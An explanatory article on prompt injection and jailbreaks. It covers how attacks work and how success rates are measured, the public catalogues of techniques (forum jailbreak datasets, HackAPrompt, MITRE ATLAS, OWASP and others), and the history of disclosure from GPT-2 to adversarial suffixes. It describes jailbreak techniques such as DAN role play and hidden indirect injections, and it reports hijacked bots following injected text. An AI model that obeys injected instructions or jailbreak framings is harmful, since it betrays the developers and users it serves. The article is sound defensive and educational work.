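# Public catalogues of prompt injection and jailbreak techniques, and why known attacks keep working

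## What prompt injection and jailbreaks are

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways of attacking software built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Safeguards here include any measure against misuse or hijacking, such as safety training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. For either attack, the attacker only has to get text in front of the model and doesn't need to break into a computer. Public catalogues, organised lists of attack methods or attack texts, now hold hundreds of examples.

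### One sequence of text

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It adds that token to the sequence and predicts again, until the answer is complete. Anything the model should take into account has to be in the sequence. For example, a company building a travel assistant writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and its software puts them at the start, followed by the user's question. If the assistant looks up a web page or email, the software adds that text to the sequence too.

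Databases have a similar problem. In an SQL injection (SQL is a language for querying databases), an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a username, and poorly written software runs it. The fix is to send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, coined "prompt injection" by analogy and hoped for a similar fix. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why: a database handles data and instructions differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token.

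Developers use tags to mark each passage in the sequence as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give some of these sources more weight than others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources for its models in the order system, developer, user and tool, from highest to lowest. Extra training on conflicts between these ranks raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on the developer-against-user part of TensorTrust, an academic benchmark, but the ranking is still a learned tendency that nothing in the model's design enforces. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as helpful but not a hard boundary.

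In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell show how weak role labels can be. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which role tag surrounded a passage. The training passages were identical apart from their tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probes on a harmless conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The probes identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, they gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least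 role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. For models that mix instructions and data in this way, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible.

### Harmless examples

Willison's first example came from Riley Goodside, who had built a toy translation prompt. The developer's part was an instruction to translate the text that followed into French. The user's part was an English sentence instructing GPT-3 to ignore the translation instruction and print a silly phrase, which it did. Goodside then added a long warning that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still printed the phrase. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user.

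Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. For example, a gardener could publish a page about tomatoes and add, in white letters on a white background, a line telling any AI system to end its summary with "the moon is a turnip". When a visitor asks an AI tool to summarise the page, the software fetches it, discards the colours and joins the developer's instructions, the visitor's request and the page's text, including the white line, into one sequence. The model has no sure way of telling that the line came from the gardener and not from the developer or the visitor. If it follows the line, the visitor gets an otherwise normal summary that ends with the remark about the moon.

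pnote.eu's *The distractible LLM* shows much the same thing happening in a real product. Its author asked Claude to check the grammar of a draft email in French and got a pirate joke. Triple quotation marks separated the draft from the request, and the cause lay inside the draft. David C's example is less innocent: a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it.

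OpenAI's example of conflicting instructions can be extended into a harmless example of a jailbreak. A developer tells a model to act as a maths tutor and not to give answers away. A student asks for the solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0. A model that follows the rule starts on the factoring instead of replying x = −1. Suppose the tutor follows the rule, and the student then asks it to play a character who reads out the answer key. If the tutor now gives the answer, the student has jailbroken it. A serious jailbreak works the same way but draws out dangerous content, such as instructions for a weapon.

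### Whose rules, and whose loss

| | Whose rules fail | Who writes the attack | Who usually bears the harm | What the attack must get past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The application developer's | The user | The developer | The model's adherence to the system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | The developer's and the user's | An outsider | The user | The model's ability to tell whose text it is processing |
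| Jailbreak | The safety rules of the model's maker or the product's developer | The user | The maker's reputation, or people outside the conversation | Safety training and any filters |

The last column matters to anyone buying protection. In a jailbreak, someone asks for something the model should give nobody, whereas the request in an injection is often ordinary, such as forwarding the latest sales figures, and is wrong only because of who is making it. A March 2024 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may therefore let the email request through. According to the post, the most common harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, and the theoretical worst case is help with a crime. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do, and ranges from a translator that talks like a pirate to an assistant that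 gives away a mailbox. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that a third party mounts an indirect injection and that the victim is often the model's own user.

Sources define these terms differently, which affects how to read the catalogues. Willison uses "prompt injection" only when software joins trusted and untrusted text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (January 2024), Willison criticised an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for classing jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", which also includes direct prompt injection. According to the vendor Pillar Security, two widely used security lists, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, still treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

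There is a case for the looser usage. Many products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides it has carried out both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. The maths tutor is an example, and OpenAI calls one of its internal benchmarks TutorJailbreak. An indirect injection can also contain a jailbreak. OpenAI traces both problems to the model following the wrong instruction. Still, a success rate for "prompt injection" means little unless the reader knows which of the two the testers tried.

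### The layers of a deployed product

After general training, the model behind a public chatbot receives safety training that makes it more likely to refuse dangerous requests. The system prompt adds rules for the particular product. Many products also have classifiers, separate AI systems that screen the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and block suspected misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which one classifier checks the input and another scores the answer token by token, so that it can cut the answer off partway.

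Tools and permissions determine what the model's output can do. Some products only display text. An agent is software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on each output and feeds the result back in. It may be able to search the web, read a mailbox or run code. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that it is dangerous to combine private data, untrusted content and a way of sending information out. The company can also log activity and ban accounts.

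These layers can fail separately. A jailbreak may get past the safety training, but the output classifier may still block it. An injection may pass every classifier and do no damage because the product lacks permission to send email. So to interpret a claim that an attack "works on" a model, readers need to know whether the tester used the finished product or reached the model through a programming interface with fewer layers.

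### Text, technique and family

A "known attack" can mean a variant, a technique, or a family. A variant is one exact attack text, which anyone can copy and paste. A technique is a general method, such as role play or encoding, that an attacker can word in many ways. A family is a group of techniques that work for the same reason.

NIST describes two families of hand-written jailbreaks. "Competing objectives" attacks set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Examples include role play and telling the model to open its reply with agreement. "Mismatched generalisation" attacks put the request in a form the model can understand but its safety training barely covered, such as a cipher or a less common language.

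In the tutoring example, the student's exact message is a variant, role play is the technique, and competing objectives is the family. If the developer blocks that message word for word, the student can change the character's name and still get the answer. The developer's claim to have fixed the attack and the student's claim that a known attack still works are both true, because the developer means the text and the student means the technique. David C likewise notes that an attacker can endlessly reword a known phrase to get past a filter that looks for it. Even if the developer trained the model to resist role play in general, an attacker could still try other techniques in the family.

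### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works under a stated definition of success. The two rates can differ greatly. If a tester tries a jailbreak ten times on each of ten requests that a model should refuse, and five of the 100 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the rate is 5% per attempt but 50% per request, counting a request as a success if any attempt on it works. If all five successes were on the same request, the rate per attempt would still be 5%, but the rate per request would be 10%.

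If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts without any improvement in the attack. The formula is only a guide, since requests differ in difficulty and attackers learn as they go.

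The same study measured the effect on Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, using 50 plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreak. The model complied with none of them when asked once, but when asked each one 100 times, at a common default setting for randomness, it gave at least one successful answer to 50% of them, as judged by a second model. A cruder check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent answers.

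The choice of judge mattered even more when the attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three small models, this technique had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase check and 2.7% with the model as judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. These results don't show how current commercial products behave, but they are a good reason to distrust any success rate reported without its judge and number of attempts.

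*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual formula for attack success rate also ignores effort, giving the same credit to an attack that succeeds on its first query and one that uses its whole budget. The paper's alternative score reduces the credit for a success with every extra step.

Effort matters most when comparing static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is fixed in advance, whereas an attacker repeatedly revises an adaptive attack in response to the target's output or the defence in use. Willison's series cites an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who tested spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. Static attacks succeeded against it 28% of the time, and automated adaptive attacks 99% of the time.

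A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for each question. (NIST uses "transferable" for attacks found on one model that also work on others.) Each study sets its own threshold for "most". Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten, each in at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that got full answers to six of the ten would not count, though its attack success rate would be 60%.

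## The public catalogues of attack techniques

Public catalogues differ mainly in what they count as one entry. Collections from forums and competitions contain the exact text of each attack. Security companies and researchers sort techniques into taxonomies, standards bodies list broader risks, and makers of testing tools turn known attacks into code that anyone can run against a model.

### Prompts from forums

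ChatGPT's users were sharing jailbreaks online within weeks of its release in November 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects a year of jailbreaks, up to December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The title refers to DAN, a character not bound by ChatGPT's rules, which many of the jailbreaks told ChatGPT to play.

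The researchers identified jailbreaks by the labels that users gave their own posts, such as the tag "Jailbreak" on Reddit. Software extracted the prompts from the posts, and two of them checked the results. This produced 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. Three people independently sorted a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). The labels therefore seem reliable, though the method misses any jailbreak that its author didn't tag. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

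Many of the 1,405 texts were near copies. Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the links. This gave 131 groups. About 91% of them had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average, while the larger groups averaged 208 days. The original DAN group lasted 276 days, from January to October 2023, and may have died out because OpenAI kept patching against it. These spans run from a group's first appearance to its last, so they measure how long people kept posting versions, not whether the versions still worked.

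Shen and colleagues took five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy barred, trying each combination five times. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 69%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. The barred subjects included financial advice and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, so the prompts account for only part of the 69%. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

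A ChatGPT update in November 2023 cut the success rate of 71% of the tested jailbreak prompts to below 10%. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised that to 86%.

No one maintains the forum collections as a whole. JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on which prompts worked, stopped updating in May 2023. From September 2023, over three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the study came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users also share ordinary prompts. The published dataset is therefore a snapshot of 2023. Researchers use it as test material, and such texts can also be used to train filters.

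### Competition data

A competition's organisers can choose the target and record every attempt, including the failures that nobody would post on a forum. HackAPrompt, held in 2023, drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges. Each used a template that gave the model an ordinary task, such as translation, and left a gap for the entrant's text. The entrant had to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. Software could check the output for an exact match, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as harmful.

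Entrants could attack GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Google's Flan-T5-XXL, and shorter attacks earned more points. They solved nine challenges within the first few days, but no one solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

The organisers published more than 600,000 prompts in two datasets, and about 78,000 of them (13%) succeeded. The larger dataset holds 560,161 attempts from a practice page, of which 7.7% succeeded. The smaller holds 41,596 prompts that entrants submitted for scoring, of which 83.2% succeeded. The organisers gave AI companies no early access, arguing that plenty of working jailbreaks were already online and that the data contained nothing harmful in itself. They warned that at least 6,000 of the prompts work only some of the time, and that model updates could stop others from working.

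Schulhoff and colleagues built a taxonomy of 29 techniques from these prompts and earlier papers. They listed every technique they could find, merged duplicates, added new ones from the competition and broke each into its parts. One addition, "context overflow", pads the input with thousands of characters to leave the model room for only a short reply. Entrants invented it to satisfy the competition's exact-match rule, because GPT-3.5 tended to print the required phrase and then keep writing, which counted as a failure.

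To see which techniques were common, the organisers had GPT-4 label 1,000 prompts, and its labels agreed with their own about 75% of the time. The label "compound instruction attack" covers any attack with two or more instructions, and almost every injection in the data fits it, whether it worked or not. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Attacks*, called it apparently the most common successful strategy, but its frequency doesn't show that it is effective.

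### Practitioners' taxonomies

People who test AI systems for a living need to write up what they did in terms that a client can follow. The Arcanum taxonomy, from the security firm of that name, is for them. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy v1.5* sets out its four dimensions:

- Intents are the attacker's goals, such as stealing data.
- Techniques are ways of manipulating the model.
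- Evasions disguise an attack from filters, for example by encoding it.
- Inputs are the places where the text can enter the system.

Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* reports that the taxonomy grew from 107 entries to 172, including 41 new techniques, 12 evasions and 9 intents. A tester can describe an attack by picking from each of these categories. Many of the new techniques involve agents or conversations in which the attacker works up to a request over several turns. Each entry has a permanent code that testers can cite in reports and clients can look up, and most entries also list the names that OWASP, MITRE and NIST use. The taxonomy is free, comes in a machine-readable file and accepts outside contributions. However, version 1.6.1 was the first to include a technique from an outside contributor, so coverage still depends heavily on the maintainers.

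HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, published its own taxonomy in June 2025. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) argue that the OWASP and MITRE lists are too coarse to guide defences against particular prompts, and propose their taxonomy as a more detailed branch beneath those lists. Its lowest level is prompts, the next is techniques, and the highest is "tactics", which are groups of techniques that exploit a similar weakness.

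The attacker's objective is recorded separately from the technique. An analyst can see that a prompt uses role play, but has to guess whether the attacker wanted the system prompt, a customer's data or banned content. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* says its testers use the objectives to define success and the techniques to plan what to try. Security products can use the same labels to make their alerts more specific.

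HiddenLayer reviews every proposed entry and does not accept a slightly reworded prompt as a new technique. *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* (Lu, 2026) lists three new techniques, four removals and three demotions to subtypes in the June 2026 revision, a net decrease of four separate techniques. One of the removed entries was "zero-shot prompting", which was too close to ordinary use of a model to be worth listing as an attack.

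The largest of these lists began as a free poster, Pangea's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*. It was by the company's researcher James Hoagland and showed over 150 methods. The security company CrowdStrike bought Pangea in 2025 and has continued the list. In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions, for a total of over 200, and it now advertises its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* as having more than 220. Each entry has a code, an example and a description, which often includes an everyday comparison. Codes beginning with PT are for ways of prompting the model, and those beginning with IM are for ways of delivering the text to it.

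Some of the July additions resemble older entries in other catalogues. "Cognitive token suppression", for example, discourages a model from using the words it would need to refuse, and HackAPrompt's taxonomy included "refusal suppression" in 2023. "Special token injection" imitates the markers that separate system, user and tool text, which HiddenLayer had already listed as control token injection. CrowdStrike may be drawing finer distinctions than the others, but the techniques it adds aren't necessarily new to attackers.

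### Standards bodies' lists

The standards lists have more influence and much less detail. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the best-known one, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The August edition (OWASP, 2026) explains each risk, gives attack scenarios and countermeasures, and maps the risks to other frameworks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving an AI system too much freedom to act). The other seven include misinformation and supply chain risks, which need not involve an attack prompt.

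According to Cyber Security News, practitioners' votes made up roughly 75% of the ranking and a set of 7,714 recorded AI incidents made up the other 25%. Prompt injection took first place for the third time, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few of the recorded incidents involved it. Its position therefore reflects practitioners' judgement more than documented harm. The practitioners may well be right, since victims don't always notice or report an injection, but the ranking is not a count of attacks.

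MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems of every kind. It borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and the techniques for achieving that aim are listed below it. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies of real attacks or tests in the May 2026 release. Every technique is backed by published research or a documented incident.

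Companies that use AI supply some of the material. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 firms, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, for work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones. It also renames entries as products change. "LLM Plugin Compromise", for example, is now "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

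MITRE's ATLAS has few entries on prompts. MITRE divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered injection. A triggered injection is set off by a user's action or a system event. *LLM Jailbreak* is a separate entry, which also covers disabling a model's safety training by altering the model itself. The two entries overlap because MITRE counts prompts meant to produce harmful content as direct injection.

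NIST's taxonomy, which the previous section drew on for its definitions, is more of a reference work. It draws on the research literature, conversations with experts and original research, and describes its terminology as a starting point that is not exhaustive. The 2025 edition added an index that gives each attack a code. Co-author Apostol Vassilev said in a presentation that the codes let people refer precisely to attacks and countermeasures, and should help companies build products that check compliance. This is the practical appeal of the standards lists for buyers, who can name a risk by its code in a contract or questionnaire so that the supplier can't claim a different definition.

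### Tools that run known attacks

Developers can use a taxonomy to decide what to test, but they still need the attacks themselves, which automated tools include. The best known of these tools is garak, which is free and maintained by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each of its probes sends a set of attack prompts, and its detectors check the replies for signs of failure. The user names a target, and according to NVIDIA, garak by default runs every active probe against it with the detectors recommended for each.

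NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a mixture of static, dynamic and adaptive probes, so some of the attacks change during the test. NVIDIA says it covers over 120 categories of vulnerability, including false statements and toxic language as well as jailbreaks and injections. With Microsoft's PyRIT, another open toolkit, testers do more of the work themselves. They build attacks on a particular product from parts such as converters, which disguise a prompt, and scorers, which grade the answer. *Augustus* (2026), a newer scanner, has more than 210 attacks and connects to 28 model providers.

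These tools make it easy to rerun hundreds of attacks after every update, which would be impractical by hand. They also include a definition of success, which most taxonomies lack. That definition can be wrong, as the previous section's example of translated requests showed, so a developer needs to read some of the replies before trusting the score. A clean result covers only the attacks the tool tried.

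### Catalogues with private contents

Some organisations announce a catalogue but don't publish its contents. Examples are the private collection of 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying reports of AI flaws, and the set of 67 attack building blocks that the research group FAR.AI uses. Attackers can't copy from these, but outsiders also can't check how many entries are near duplicates or whether any still work, so they have to take the stated size on trust.

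Attackers keep private collections too. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to post prompts on public sites, for fear of detection. On average, jailbreaks reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, but one group took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A public collection can therefore be months behind what some attackers already use.

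### One injection in three taxonomies

The tomato page from the previous section contains an instruction in white letters to mention the moon. If a visitor's AI tool follows the instruction, an analyst could file the incident in three ways, depending on the taxonomy.

| Taxonomy | What the analyst would record | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, code AML.T0051.001 | How the line was worded and what it asked for |
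| Arcanum | Input: a web page. Technique: indirect injection. Intent: manipulating the output | A clear place for the white lettering |
| HiddenLayer | Objective: task redirection, a loss of integrity. Technique: perhaps none | The route through a web page |

The white lettering is hard to classify. Arcanum's evasions get text past filters, but white lettering hides the line only from the human visitor, and a filter would still receive the text. MITRE's *Indirect* mentions that an attacker may hide the prompt from the user. HiddenLayer's analyst might list no technique because the line is a plain instruction, and Parker and colleagues accept that a malicious prompt may use no special technique. The line would be a "simple instruction attack" in HackAPrompt's taxonomy.

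The best record depends on who needs it. A team deciding where to put a filter needs to know that the text came from a web page, which ATLAS and Arcanum would record. HiddenLayer's objective is more useful for judging how serious the incident was, since that depends on what the line made the system do. But none of the three classifications shows whether the same line would work on another product, or on this one next month. ATLAS comes closest, but its case studies and maturity filter only cover past attacks and how established a technique is.

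### Why the totals cannot be compared

| Catalogue | What counts as one entry | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, December 2023 | A jailbreak text | 1,405 |
| HackAPrompt datasets, 2023 | An attempt, successful or not | About 602,000 |
| HackAPrompt taxonomy, 2023 | A technique | 29 |
| Arcanum, version 1.6.1 | An intent, technique, evasion or input | 172 |
| CrowdStrike, current list | A prompting technique or an injection method | Over 220 |
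| MITRE ATLAS, May 2026 | A technique against any kind of AI system | About 101 |
| OWASP Top 10, August 2026 | A risk | 10 |
| garak | A category of vulnerability | Over 120 |

The larger lists often just split techniques more finely, so this table doesn't show that CrowdStrike has found eight times as many techniques as HackAPrompt, or that OWASP has overlooked most of them. Suppose a catalogue has ten techniques, five evasions and four inputs. If it lists them separately, as Arcanum does, it has 19 entries. If it lists every combination, it has 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 entries but describes the same attacks. If it also counted every wording separately, the number of entries would have no limit.

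The total can change even within one catalogue. ATLAS has about 101 techniques, or about 170 if sub-techniques are counted. LayerX, a browser security company, simply reports 170 techniques, alongside the same 57 case studies. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, so an attack that serves several goals appears several times. Prompt injection, for example, is listed under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. The generative AI part of NIST's index has 20 lines but only 13 different codes. The forum study's 131 groups are based on similar wording, so two role-play jailbreaks with little text in common would fall into different groups even though they use the same technique.

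Other lists classify attacks differently. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, sorts prompt attacks into four categories of impact, such as goal hijacking. A study of people who attack models by hand, which NVIDIA summarises, found 35 techniques in 12 strategies. Lasso Security's *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection* acknowledges that the field has not settled on a standard classification. The cross-references in Arcanum's entries help analysts match names across lists, but they don't make the totals comparable.

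Several of the companies that keep these lists also sell protection, so a long list is good advertising for them, though it may also reflect careful research. CrowdStrike calls its taxonomy the industry's largest in the same announcement that promotes its detection product. A buyer whose supplier promises to cover 200 techniques should ask which version of which list the supplier used, how many variants of each technique it tried, and how many of them got through.

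## How disclosure of attacks on language models has been handled since 2019

AI researchers took most of their early ideas about disclosure from computer security. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which took reports of flaws and passed them to the software's maker. This grew into coordinated disclosure, called "responsible disclosure" in older sources, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of secrecy is called an embargo. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days and then publishes whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90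 days.

An embargo makes sense when the developer can use the time. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that programmers can often patch ordinary software within weeks, and that the patch removes the flaw completely and may reach users automatically. Language model developers have rarely had such a patch, so the people in the following cases also had to decide what delaying disclosure was meant to achieve.

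### GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

The idea of borrowing disclosure practices from computer security predates their use for language models. In 2018, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported a dispute over whether researchers should publish work that could do harm. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, thought that in rare cases they shouldn't. Several experts suggested following responsible disclosure, which might mean holding a paper back until a countermeasure was ready.

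On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company published a paper and a much smaller model with 117 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this limited release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

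The borrowed term fitted loosely, because GPT-2 had no flaw to repair and OpenAI was both the finder and the maker. The delay was meant to give other people time to prepare, and to limit at first how many organisations could build something similar. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and that it wasn't sure the decision was right. A fast.ai post the next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), noted that uncertainty and set out a case for release that its author thought had received little serious attention.

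OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners in AI and security. It had considered how easily people could use each size to write coherent text, and how soon others were likely to build similar models. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August.

By then other teams had made their own decisions about releasing models. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that a malicious group could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The University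 of Washington team behind Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could study it, published its code but at first gave the largest versions only to researchers who asked by email. The team opened these to everyone several months later. Salesforce published its full model immediately.

OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019, when it published the full model. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so the last step seemed to add little risk. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full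 model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

We can't tell from this whether the staging prevented any harm. The smaller versions and the Brown copy had been available for months, and people might have found little use for the full model even if OpenAI had released it in February. The experiment did show that a developer's embargo can only delay the spread of a capability if outsiders can rebuild it.

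### Prompt injection, reported and then posted, 2022

The first known private report of prompt injection reached OpenAI on May 3, 2022. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, had found that text supplied for GPT-3 to classify could override the task. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), he emailed OpenAI the same day and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples on May 4. An older version of its account adds that on May 19 the company sent ideas for reducing the risk. Preamble's plan, which it later described in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, was to mark instructions as "trusted" or "untrusted" tokens so that the model would not carry out commands from user data.

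Preamble's timeline lists no agreed deadline and no fix. OpenAI may have worked on the problem without telling Preamble, but in September GPT-3 still followed injected instructions. On September 11, Riley Goodside posted the translation examples described earlier on Twitter. The next day Willison wrote about them and named the attack prompt injection. He thought it mattered because developers were already building software on GPT-3's paid interface.

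After the examples were published, people tried to fix the problem in public too. Goodside proposed putting the user's text in a stricter quoted format, but a reader, Brian Mastenbrook, found an attack that still seemed to work. Another reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already took the instruction and the input in separate fields, but Willison reported that injections in the input field still worked.

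Misuse followed within days, though it was mostly playful. On September 15, a recruitment startup, remoteli.io, launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database now lists the event as *Incident 352*. Some of these users probably got the idea from Goodside's posts and Willison's article, but the attack was simple enough that others might have found it by playing with the bot.

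Preamble published its correspondence on September 22, 142 days after the first email. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Cefalu said this was because the attack was in the news and people were now using it "in the wild".

Accounts of who discovered prompt injection therefore differ according to whether they count the private report or the public one. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) credits Cefalu with reporting it and says it stayed under responsible disclosure until Goodside released it publicly. Preamble published its own report 11 days after Goodside's posts, although Selvi's wording could suggest that Goodside published it. Preamble claims the discovery and credits Willison with the name. It had also written a research paper on such attacks, which Willison's article lists as "very recent", so the secrecy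 may already have been ending when Goodside posted.

### Jailbreaks posted without notice, 2022 and 2023

The people who shared DAN and other jailbreaks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not warn OpenAI privately, so it generally learned of them when the public did. When OpenAI updated the model in response, users wrote new versions of the prompts. Some Discord users tried to keep their prompts secret so that OpenAI would not block them.

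In April 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme, which paid people up to $20,000 for reporting flaws. It excluded jailbreaks, on the grounds that problems with a model's answers are not separate bugs that a developer can fix one by one. Someone with a new version of the DAN jailbreak could report it through a feedback form without payment, or post it online, where other users welcomed such prompts.

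### Adversarial suffixes, July 2023

Until mid-2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues (2023), showed how a program could write them. The program adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It then swaps tokens one at a time, using the inner workings of an open-weight model to choose swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish. Suffixes made on small open models also worked on commercial ones, often on ChatGPT and much less often on Claude 2.

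Before publishing, the researchers told the companies whose commercial models they had attacked. They then released the paper and the code. They said they published in full because the attack was simple to carry out, similar methods had already appeared in the research literature, and any determined team would have found it eventually.

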